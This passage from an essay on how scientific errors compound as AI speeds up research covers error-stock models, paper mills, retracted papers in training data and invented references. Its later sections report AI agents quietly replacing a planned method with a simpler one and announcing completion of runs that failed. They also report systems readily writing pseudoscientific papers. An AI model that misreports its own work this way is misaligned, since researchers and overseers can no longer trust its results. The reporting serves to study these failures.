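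The argument has two weaknesses. A list of discarded theories contains only the errors that people have found, so it can't show how many remain. Errors can also do harm for a long time before scientists correct them. Phlegm, another of Mastroianni's examples, belonged to a theory of bodily fluids that doctors used for many centuries to justify bleeding their patients before scientists discarded it.

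### Candidate genes for depression

Candidate-gene research is a modern example of slow correction. A researcher would choose a gene for a biological reason, perhaps because it affects how the brain handles serotonin, and test whether one version of it was more common in people with depression. Others asked whether the gene mattered more under certain conditions, such as stress or lack of exercise.

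In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most commonly studied genes from about three decades of this work, using samples large enough to detect small effects. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study that itself found no significant associations, reports that they found little evidence linking the suspected variants to depression. Genome-wide studies, which scan variants across all of a person's DNA in very large samples, explain why. They have linked depression to dozens or hundreds of places in the genome, each with a very small effect. A study of one gene in a modest sample had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

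Such studies nevertheless kept producing positive results. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, points to small samples and flexible analysis, which lets researchers choose among several outcomes and environments. As with ego depletion, these practices make false positives common. A team that runs 12 independent tests of an irrelevant gene has a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result.

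Research on candidate genes for depression continued after the 2019 test. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* (2021) reported no link between the disorder and any of its six genes in a sample from Pakistan, but recommended studying the same six in more detail. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) tried to establish which candidate genes were associated with the disorder, using studies published between 2012 and 2019. The 2026 review is more sceptical, calling it unlikely that a single common variant has a large and reliable influence on how exercise affects depression, though it still describes many of the reported findings as biologically plausible.

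### Whether a user would notice

Amyloid-beta star 56 and the candidate genes differed mainly in what happened to researchers who tried to use the result. Laboratories had to find the amyloid cluster before they could study it, so those that couldn't find it had nothing to build on. A team that built on a candidate gene ran another small, flexible study, which had a good chance of seeming to find an effect even if the gene was irrelevant. If the study failed, the team could blame a different population or environment. Belief in ego depletion lasted for much the same reasons.

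Researchers drop results that fail in their own work, but this protects a field only when false results actually fail there. Candidate-gene researchers could run many studies without finding out that a result was false, because each new study had the same weakness as the ones before it. The correction came from much larger samples and a different method. Mastroianni could fairly reply that the better research prevailed, as he would expect. But until that research existed, readers had no reliable way to pick out the best of the small studies, because a lucky false positive looks just like a real discovery.

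Doctors are often in the same position as the candidate-gene researchers. Many critically ill patients die whichever fluid they receive, so a doctor who used hydroxyethyl starch could not have noticed an extra 15 or so deaths per 1,000 patients.

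## How errors would compound as output accelerates

The harm a false result does depends on how long it goes undetected and how much people build on it in the meantime. A simple model illustrates how these quantities combine and what would change if research sped up. It is not a forecast, and its numbers are invented except where the text gives a source.

### Conclusions that need several premises

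Suppose a conclusion depends on ten premises, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The other 40 percent of the time, at least one premise is wrong and the conclusion is unsupported, though it may still be true, like C in the wheat example.

Redundant support makes a conclusion much less likely to lose its basis. If each premise rests on two independent results, either of which would be enough, the premise fails only when both are wrong. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, so the conclusion loses its support about 2.5 percent of the time.

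Correlated errors undo much of this gain. Suppose each result is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but 1 percent of the time a shared fault, such as a contaminated benchmark, makes both results supporting a premise wrong. The conclusion then loses its support 11 percent of the time. If the two results are always wrong together, the second adds nothing and the figure returns to 40 percent.

A conclusion that depends on several different premises is less likely to fail if their errors are correlated than if they are independent. Suppose ten premises come from the same AI model, and there is a 5 percent chance that all are wrong and a 95 percent chance that all are right. The conclusion then fails only 5 percent of the time, but when it does, every other conclusion that depends on that model fails too. A field that works this way could have few visible errors for years and then lose a large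 part of its results at once.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) give a simple statistical model in which *n* results with correlation ϱ carry as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ϱ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten results count as about five independent ones, 100 as about nine, and 1,000 as just under ten. If an AI system repeats a study 1,000 times with the same data and methods, we may therefore learn hardly more than we did from the first 100 repetitions.

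### The stock of undetected errors

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 results a year, 5 percent of them are wrong, and someone exposes each error after four years on average. The number of undetected errors in the literature at any time is

output rate × error rate × mean detection delay = 10,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 2,000.

If output rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the stock of undetected errors eventually rises from 2,000 to 20,000. To keep it at 2,000, the field would have to make a tenth as many errors per result, find them ten times as fast, or do some of both.

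The formula applies to a field whose output has been steady for a while. During rapid growth most errors are recent, so the stock is smaller than the formula gives for current output. If output doubles every year and each error takes exactly four years to find, the stock is about 1.35 times the current yearly number of errors instead of four times.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use nearly the same formula, known in queueing theory as Little's law, but add a factor for the size of each error. They define "phantom evidence" as the gap between how strong a result looks and how strong it is. The stock of phantom evidence is the rate at which people publish results with such a gap, times the average gap, times the average time until someone corrects it. This is more informative than a count of errors, in which a slight exaggeration and a complete fiction each count as one.

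In their example, errors can be made much faster than they are corrected. Each analysis has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a convincing result when there is nothing to find, so after about 35 analyses the chance of at least one such result is about half. A researcher who tries ten analyses a day reaches that point in three and a half days. The assumed timescale for correction is ten years.

Kamitani and Shirakawa expect AI to make all three factors worse, or at least not to improve the last one. Their first two predictions are plausible, since AI makes it easy to write papers and try many analyses. Their claim that correction will not speed up has less support. They argue that correction needs independent data, independent teams and human scrutiny. Drug trials do need these, but computer experiments can be checked faster, and researchers exposed the problems in those with Qwen2.5 within months.

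Some errors are never found. Kamitani and Shirakawa call results that nobody checks "zombie findings". If these make up even a small share of errors, their number keeps growing as long as the field publishes, however quickly researchers find the rest.

### A younger literature

If output has been doubling every *D* months for a long time, the total number of published results also doubles every *D* months. The total *T* months ago was therefore 2^(−T/D) times today's total, so the share of results less than *T* months old is 1 − 2^(−T/D).

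The table uses a delay of 21.3 months, the median time to retraction for the trials in the VITALITY study. The last column assumes that 5 percent of results are wrong and that every error comes to light after exactly that delay.

| Output doubles every | Share of results younger than 21.3 months | Undetected errors as a share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 71% | 3.5% |
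| 3 months | 99% | 5.0% |

Acceleration does not by itself make new results less reliable, so the share of undetected errors never exceeds 5 percent. But it does make old, well-tested results a smaller share of the literature. A researcher in a slow field can mostly use work old enough for someone to have caught its errors, while in a field that doubles every three months, almost none of the literature is that old.

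A long delay has the same effect even without acceleration. The problems with the amyloid-beta star 56 images took about sixteen years to become public. If that delay were typical, 52 percent of the papers in a literature that doubles every 15 years would be less than sixteen years old, and so still within the delay.

### Chains of reliance

So far the model has counted the errors themselves, but other results may come to rely on each of them. The reliance number, *R*, is the average number of new results that rely directly on one result. If *R* stays the same at each step, the number of results that rely on an error after *n* generations, directly or through other results, is

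R + R² + R³ + … + Rⁿ.

| R | After 2 generations | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 20 | 170 |

The chain dies out below 1, and the total stays under one result per error (the 1.00 in the table is rounded up). The chain grows without limit above 1, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person. The formula counts a later result twice if that result relies on the error by two routes, so it overstates the total once errors affect a large part of a field.

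If research speeds up but errors take just as long to expose, each error can spread through more generations of work before it is found. Suppose an error takes three years to expose, and it takes 18 months to build one result on another. Two generations fit into that time, so if each flawed result passes the error to an average of 1.5 others (*R* = 1.5), the error spreads to 3.75 later results. If research speeds up fivefold, ten generations fit, and the error spreads to about 170. With an *R* of 0.5, the same acceleration raises the figure only from 0.75 to about 1.

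This assumes that exposing an error still takes three years. When people find errors by trying to use a result, faster use also exposes errors faster, so the delay may stay at two generations however short a generation becomes. The danger is greatest where exposure depends on something AI cannot easily speed up, such as following patients for years or waiting for a university to finish an investigation.

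Citation evidence suggests that *R* may be small for most false results, since most citations only mention the earlier work. But *R* cannot be small for all results. Every arrow in a dependency graph leaves one result and arrives at another, so the average number of results that rely on a result equals the average number of results it relies on. In the wheat example, four arrows connect six results, so both averages are 0.67. If results in a field rely on an average of two earlier results from that field, the average *R* there is also 2.

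Such averages conceal large differences. In the wheat example, three of the four arrows start at A. An average of 1.5 could come from one result in a hundred that 150 others need, while nobody uses the other 99. Most errors would then affect no later work, but an error in the one heavily used result would undermine the 150 that need it. People are also most likely to find errors in results that are widely used, so the relevant *R* is the one for false results before their errors are found, and nobody seems to have measured it.

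### How fast validation grows

The validation backlog consists of results that nobody has yet validated but others may already be using. In the next table, a field's output starts at 1,000 results a year and doubles every year. Its members can validate 800 results in the first year, and the last three columns show the backlog under different assumptions about later years.

| Year | New results | Validation stays at 800 a year | Validation doubles every year | Validation triples every year |
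|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 11,800 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 27,000 | 6,200 | 0 |

If validation stays fixed, the backlog after five years would take almost 34 years to clear. If validation doubles along with output, the backlog still grows but never exceeds six months' work. If validation triples, the backlog disappears in the second year.

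The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) estimates that if this continued for five years while human checking stayed fixed, the gap between what agents produce and what people can check would grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000. But completing longer tasks does not necessarily produce more results, and agents that can do longer tasks can presumably also do longer checks. The range is therefore better read as an illustration of what could happen if people did all the checking than as a prediction.

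Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a field can filter its literature only while the effort needed to check each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the field's capacity. The effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep many bad ones out, and AI has removed much of that effort. Ma doubts that better AI will solve this by itself. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using poor systems as long as journals and universities reward plausible papers. Better generation also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which someone still has to check separately.

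The argument about incentives is the stronger of the two. Computers can check papers in parallel, just as they can write them, and in mathematics checking can be faster than discovery. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof in about a fifth of the time AI agents needed to find it. But Ma is right that a prose paper makes checking harder than it has to be, because each reader has to work out again which evidence supports which claim.

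The backlog can look more alarming than it is, because not every result needs checking. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) use "verification debt" for all the unresolved claims that build up when research outpaces checking, which is close to the whole backlog. Celik and Al-Hashimi count only claims that someone has used in a later claim or decision. If people use one in fifty of the 27,000 unvalidated results in the table, this narrower debt is 540 results, which would take less than a year to check even at the original rate. But it is hard to identify those 540, and Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that each further use makes a claim's original basis harder to reconstruct.

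### What researchers have measured

Zong and Zhang report that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers. Submissions doubled about every 4.2 years, and at that pace about a quarter of all submissions would be younger than 21.3 months, compared with 8 percent for science as a whole. Submissions exceed published output, however, because reviewers reject many of them.

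Paper mills are the clearest case of errors growing faster than corrections. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products into a set of 32,786 papers and compared its growth with that of other kinds of paper.

| Kind of paper | Yearly number doubles every |
|---|---|
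| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years |
| Papers with comments on PubPeer | 3.6 years |
| All scientific papers | 15 years |

If these rates continued for ten years, paper-mill output would grow about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold. Journals had retracted 28.7 percent of the suspected paper-mill papers that the researchers could find in a large publication database, and the researchers expect only about a quarter of such papers ever to be retracted.

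These growth rates are less certain than they look because Richardson and colleagues could count only papers that someone had already flagged. They acknowledge that part of the growth may come from people looking harder. The New York Times (2025) reports the team's estimate that there may be 100 times as many paper-mill products as anyone has identified. If so, the growth in identified products may be due more to increased searching than to increased output from the mills.

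Retractions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that retractions per published paper double about every five years. The figures in the table imply a similar doubling time of a little over four years. The increase could mean that more papers are bad, that journals catch more of the bad ones, or both.

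Richardson and colleagues also report more encouraging findings about how much work validation takes. In 2023, most retractions came in batches of more than ten papers, so one investigation can deal with many papers. At the journal *PLOS One*, 45 editors, or 0.25 percent of its editors, had handled 30.2 percent of the retracted articles. Errors that cluster like this take much less work to find than scattered ones. But the people behind them adapt. After a major index removed a group of journals, one company that guarantees publication dropped those journals from its list and added others in their place.

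The best evidence on error rates comes from large replication projects. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, cite success rates below 30 percent in social psychology, around 50 percent in cognitive psychology, and around 67 percent for studies published in *Nature* and *Science*. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was false, and most fields have no such project. The evidence on detection delay covers only errors that somebody found. Nobody seems to have measured the length of a generation, the number of results that a field validates each year, or *R*. Output growth is therefore the best-measured quantity, but we can't determine from it alone whether errors will compound.

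### Whether more research corrects a false claim

Whether more research corrects individual errors sooner depends on what gets published, as *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) shows. In the paper's model, researchers repeatedly test the same claim, and journals publish every positive result but only some negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each publication without allowing for this bias, until they are confident enough to treat the claim as fact or discard it.

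Suppose tests detect a real effect 80 percent of the time and, when there is no effect, report one 5 percent of the time. A published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and a negative result divides them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20). Readers who start at even odds reach 4,096 to 1 after three positive results in a row, which meets the strictest standard that Nissen and colleagues considered.

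If journals publish 5 percent of negative results, about half of the *published* tests of a false claim are positive. A positive result changes readers' belief more than a negative one does, so their belief in the false claim rises on average with each publication. By the paper's formulas, more research tends to establish a false claim when journals publish less than about 9 percent of negative results, and to expose it when they publish more. Below that threshold, demanding stronger evidence hardly helps, because readers wait for more of the same biased publications.

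Nissen and colleagues cite evidence that some research has been close to this threshold. In a set of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Flexible analysis raises the threshold a lot. If the real false positive rate is 25 percent but readers believe it is 5 percent, journals have to publish about 59 percent of negative results before research starts to correct the error on average.

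Faster research would move a field more quickly in the direction it is already going. If automated researchers published all their negative results, which would take them little effort, this speed could help clear away false claims. Nissen and colleagues found that false claims are accepted as fact less often if journals grow more willing to publish negative results as a claim gains acceptance. Journals have some reason to do this, because a failed test of a widely accepted claim is surprising.

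The model covers one claim at a time. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) follows many hypotheses at once and gives each a tally, equal to its published positive findings minus its published negative ones. In one example, only one in 1,000 new hypotheses is true. Fewer than 2 percent of hypotheses are true after a single positive finding, compared with over 80 percent of those with a tally of three or more.

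The rate of replication has little effect on how reliable a given tally is. It mainly determines how many hypotheses reach a high tally. If AI multiplied new findings but not replications, a tally of three would be about as reliable as it is now, but a larger share of the literature would stay at a tally of one, where most hypotheses in this example are false.

In this model, the rate of false positives and the share of new hypotheses that are true matter most. Suppose one in ten of the ideas human researchers test is true, while an automated researcher tests everything it can think of and only one in a hundred is true. With the same methods, the share of positive findings that are true falls from 64 to 14 percent. If the automated researcher were better than people at choosing which ideas to test, that share would rise instead. McElreath and Smaldino also stress that whatever makes the first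 findings unreliable usually makes the replications unreliable too, so an AI system that repeats its own flawed method can't be expected to catch the flaw.

The two models seem to conflict on whether to publish negative results. Nissen and colleagues found no advantage in withholding any of them, while McElreath and Smaldino found that it does little harm to leave a new hypothesis unpublished when its first test fails. Publishing all such failures can even divert replications to ideas that nobody believed. Both groups favor publishing failed replications, which McElreath and Smaldino consider usually more informative than successful ones. The conflict is mostly about ideas that nobody has built on yet, and McElreath and Smaldino admit that they left out the effort people waste by repeating each other's unpublished failures.

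### Publishing first and replicating later

Lewandowsky and Oberauer argue for tolerating a backlog of unreplicated results. They simulated a community that runs 100 experiments in a field where 9 percent of the possible effects are real. Under one policy, researchers replicate every significant result before they publish it. Under the other, they publish immediately, and the community replicates only the results that attract interest, roughly the top tenth by citations.

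Publishing first led to about as many true and interesting discoveries as replicating everything first. It needed about ten fewer experiments, or 10 percent of the total effort, because only results that attracted interest were replicated. When a perfect theory guided the choice of experiments, replicating first took nearly 40 percent more effort, and at least 50 percent more if well-supported findings of no effect also had to be replicated. Publishing first kept its advantage when Lewandowsky and Oberauer added flexible analysis or outright fraud to the simulation.

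The simulation leaves out the experiments that other researchers waste by building on false results. On average, its 100 experiments produce 11.75 significant results, of which 4.55 are false, so publishing first creates a literature in which 39 percent of the unreplicated results are wrong. If each false result leads to more than about two wasted experiments, the waste exceeds the ten experiments that publishing first saves. With one experiment per result, this happens by the second generation if *R* is 1.5, but never happens if *R* is 0.5.

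The proposal works best if researchers replicate results before building on them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer acknowledge that researchers don't do this now, and they consider misplaced trust in unreplicated results particularly serious in clinical trials. They suggest that journals publish new findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citing them or reporting them in the media, and withdraw them if a replication fails. A year is a modest wait in psychology, but in a field where one result leads to the next in a few months, it would delay several rounds of work, and researchers would be strongly tempted to ignore the embargo.

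Psychologists disagree about how much harm unreplicated results do. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence*, Richard Shiffrin argues that readers ignore most weak results, as they ignore about half of all publications. His co-author E.-J. Wagenmakers fears that false findings could become so common that nobody can tell which results are worth following up, citing behavioural priming as an example. Shiffrin is probably right about the typical weak paper, but readers did not ignore the priming studies, which were famous.

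### When the capacity to validate shrinks

In the table of backlogs, the field's capacity to validate never shrinks. *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026), which presents an economic growth model from Toulouse, treats that capacity as a stock that wears out unless people maintain it. The model divides knowledge into frontier knowledge, which is new and verified, and derivative knowledge, which recombines what already exists and includes text written by AI. In the model, frontier research becomes less productive as the derivative share rises. Evaluators also get worse at judging research, because they have more derivative material to sort through and they learn from a contaminated literature.

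The model has two points of no return. Past one, which Nguyen calls the derivative trap, frontier knowledge shrinks and research subsidies can't revive it. Past the other, the governance trap, evaluators distinguish frontier from derivative knowledge too poorly for any screening to work. In the main simulation, the governance trap comes about nine years earlier, while the usual measures of innovation still look healthy, partly because weak evaluators mistake derivative work for frontier work. Doing nothing costs the equivalent of 6.8 percent of consumption. Nguyen concludes that governments should fund evaluation before they fund more research.

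The figures of nine years and 6.8 percent deserve little confidence. Nguyen sets the model's numbers using estimates of how much scientific writing AI has altered, such as 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts by September 2024, and treats the altered share as a loss of quality. But using AI to improve the English in an abstract does not make the finding any less new. Nguyen acknowledges that such data indicate only the direction and rough timing of the effects.

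The result also depends on the assumption that AI helps derivative work more than frontier work. Nguyen notes that if this is wrong, the feedback reverses and the quality of knowledge rises. The assumption already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI systems have since settled several long-standing open problems.

The idea that a field can lose its ability to validate is more convincing than the simulation. Nguyen cites a group of microbiology journals that had to contact 6.8 reviewers per manuscript, up from 4.8. If experienced reviewers give up and younger researchers never learn to check work in detail, validation could slow as output grows, and the backlog would grow even faster than if validation capacity stayed fixed.

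## AI systems as readers, authors and checkers of research

AI systems learn from a literature that contains errors, and the papers they write introduce more errors and add to the validation backlog. They can also check papers, which could reduce the backlog and help find errors sooner. Much of the evidence on how well they check papers comes from models that companies have since replaced.

### Retracted papers in training data

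Language models learn from large collections of text, which often include a paper but not its retraction. Sébastien Gracia searched peS2o, the scientific part of a public training dataset, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200, or roughly one in three (*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*). In a sample of 145, the dataset contained no mention of the retraction for 115 (79 percent). An AI model did the checking, which makes these figures less certain, but even a large error would leave thousands of retracted papers unmarked.

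Deleting the retracted papers would not remove their claims from the data. Nearly all the reviews that cited the retracted SIRT2 paper, for example, repeated its main finding as fact, and a filter for retracted papers would leave those reviews in.

It is harder to show that flawed training data causes flawed answers. Gracia tested this with EU laws that the EU had officially corrected. Five models answered 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to either the corrected or the uncorrected version, and 45 percent of those gave the uncorrected one. Only one answer amounted to "I don't know." But a model trained on a legal dataset full of uncorrected laws was no more likely to favor the errors than the general model it was built from, so the training data may not be the cause.

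When Gracia showed the five models both versions of a passage, they picked the corrected one only 53 percent of the time. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites two tests from 2025 in which chatbots handled retracted papers badly. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, and none of the assessments mentioned the retractions or other concerns. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

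A system that looks papers up before answering could avoid these mistakes, because the warnings are usually available. OpenAlex, a free index of research, marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample as retracted. Nobody seems to have repeated the two chatbot tests with current models, so it is unclear how often these models check for retractions.

### References to papers that do not exist

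Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references. The journal's editor still questioned one, which the chatbot had invented. In a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), Topaz said this prompted an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *The Lancet* published the audit in May 2026.

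The audit found 4,046 references to papers that do not exist. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports about four such references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. The rate began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277 over the same period. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 percent of the affected papers.

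The timing suggests that chatbots were responsible, since they became popular in 2023 and a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and paper mills may have contributed. According to Practical Neurology, they estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they had missed.

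Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team had used. They counted references whose titles matched nothing in the databases and estimated that the number for 2025 was 146,932 above its level before chatbots. This method is better for estimating a total than for judging a single reference, since a real but obscure report may also have no match.

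Expert reviewers can miss even obviously fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references from 53 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

An invented reference undermines a paper's findings only if they rely on it. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University criticised the *Lancet* audit for not separating references that findings rely on from mere mentions. Hosseini thinks AI-generated citations that are not wholly invented are a bigger problem. That seems right, because software can easily detect that a cited paper does not exist, but it is much harder to tell whether a real paper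 supports the sentence that cites it.

Reviews contained more invented references than other papers (16.7 per 10,000 papers, against 10.6), and Topaz worries that these references will affect clinical guidelines. Reviews have longer reference lists, which probably explains part of the difference.

The problem may now be receding. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Published counts do not show a decline yet. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. If the newest models have stopped inventing references, published papers will not reflect this for some months. But a September 2026 test of 26 models is titled *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language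 Models* (2026), so any improvement is either very recent or limited to some systems.

The same study cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If that is right, more than 99 percent of AI-assisted papers contain no invented reference that the *Lancet* audit could detect.

### Failures of automated researchers

An automated researcher can also report work that it did not do as planned, which is harder to spot than an invented reference. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine learning projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed, including one meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a particular planning method. With 1 percent of the training done, the agent ran into computing limits and rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard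 method, which it called "vastly more efficient". A paper based on the rewritten program could have reported results for the original idea, which had not been tested.

Trehan and Chopra also saw agents declare success despite obvious failures. A conference for AI-written research accepted a paper from the fourth project, which was about detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. People had helped edit the paper, partly to tone down its claims.

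Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a larger measurement, on a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows. The best systems completed 20. When the researchers ran ten different models in Claude Code, three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. If a system completed 20 workflows and reported three-quarters of its 77 failures as complete, about 58 of its 78 completion messages would be false.

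Newer models fail less often. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percent and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent. These scores do not measure whether newer models are more honest about their failures. If a system with a 65 percent success rate still claimed success in three-quarters of its failures, about 29 percent of its claims of success would be false.

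Results also depend on the task and on the software around the model. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two open problems for six days, and experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo, a Google system, uses the same model for its coding and experiments, and human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be about as good as accepted conference papers. Its tasks came with programs that could score its results automatically, which probably helped a lot.

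Automated researchers offer little protection against a dishonest user. *PseudoBench* (2026) asked seven systems to write papers supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine. The systems almost never refused, and on average took between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper. None scored above 27.4 out of 100 for resistance. That score is a little misleading, because good organisation lowers it even when the report weakens the claim. The test also does not show how often an honest user would get a false paper, because the instructions asked the systems to support the claims.

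Outsiders often can't check what an automated research system did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these systems, a few of which came before language models. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent.

### Whether AI will revive dead results

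Chauhan argues that automated researchers can spread errors without making anything up. Publication bias makes hypotheses look more successful in the literature than they are, and Chauhan calls the difference the null result gap:

gap = share of published hypotheses that look successful − share that are true.

In psychology, Chauhan assumes that about 92 percent of published hypotheses look successful. When a project repeated 100 studies, about 36 percent replicated, which is roughly 56 percentage points lower.

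An automated researcher could make this worse in three steps. First, it searches for papers similar to its hypothesis, which tends to turn up papers that support it. Second, it summarises mixed findings too confidently. Third, an automated reviewer prefers confident, novel claims when choosing which ideas to pursue. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the bias 2.18 times.

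The 2.18 figure deserves little weight. Chauhan based the multipliers loosely on findings from related research and did not measure them in any automated researcher. The 1.4 multiplier rests partly on publication bias, which the gap already includes. The model also excludes multipliers below 1, so it cannot represent a system that looks for failed replications and reduces the bias.

Chauhan uses ego depletion as an example. An AI system that found only the early papers could propose new ways to improve self-control based on them, and every reference would be genuine. But the failed replications of ego depletion are famous, so a current system would probably find them. The danger is greater with obscure results, because there may be no published failed replication to find.

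Chauhan also expects AI output to be reused as evidence, with one system making a false claim, a second repeating it, and a third counting the two papers as independent support. Topaz fears a similar cycle with invented references. The closest thing to an observed case is a reference to a nonexistent computer vision paper, which Ansari found in a NeurIPS paper. The same reference had appeared in the first version of a preprint by other researchers, who later corrected it. Ansari thinks a language model learned the reference from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors may have copied it themselves.

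Most of Chauhan's argument is therefore still a prediction. Researchers have documented the literature's bias and chatbots' failure to mention retractions, but nobody seems to have shown an automated researcher reviving a refuted effect, or one system's false *finding* being used to support another's. Chauhan acknowledges that the evidence for such a loop is only indirect.

### AI systems as checkers

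The *Lancet* audit shows that AI can help with validation on a scale too large for people to manage by hand. The team checked more than 97 million references. Topaz says the hardest part was avoiding false alarms. If the software had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references the audit found. The team used several stages of automated screening, including a language model, and people checked the results. Topaz puts the final accuracy at 91 percent.

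Checking whether a finding is correct is harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an AI agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. Not every concern will turn out to be an error, but hardly anyone reruns published calculations, so even a checker that raises many false alarms could expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed for years.

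AI systems have also become much better at repeating computer-based studies. On the hardest tasks in the benchmark CORE-Bench, the best score rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. In 2026, however, none of the agents tested on another benchmark, PRBench, could reproduce a physics paper from start to finish.

AI checkers catch some kinds of error better than others. Given a program's execution logs, they caught nearly all the failures that researchers had planted in its runs, but they caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation. For comparison, human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript.

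A checker built on the same model as the author may share the author's mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. Under Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula for correlated results, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.3 votes.

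That study measured errors that the judges shared with one another, which an author may not share. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so both kinds of overlap are likely. Models also tend to rate their own output too highly. Using a checker from a different company reduces the problem but does not remove it. It helps more to use checks that do not rely on a model's opinion, such as looking up a reference in a database, rerunning the code or checking a mathematical proof in Lean.

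### An experiment with agent swarms

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran an experiment in 2026. They gave groups of AI agents a research topic or a whole field, along with papers, software and an instruction to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Most of the agents used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The agents ran on one computer, through subscriptions that cost $800 a month. A fresh agent had to review every result.

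In the few weeks to 25 September, the AI agents produced material for 45 papers in optimisation theory and physical science, 22 of them complete drafts, and eight proposals for laboratory research. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They estimate that one person would need more than seven months to review all 53 items, at three working days each. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking its output.

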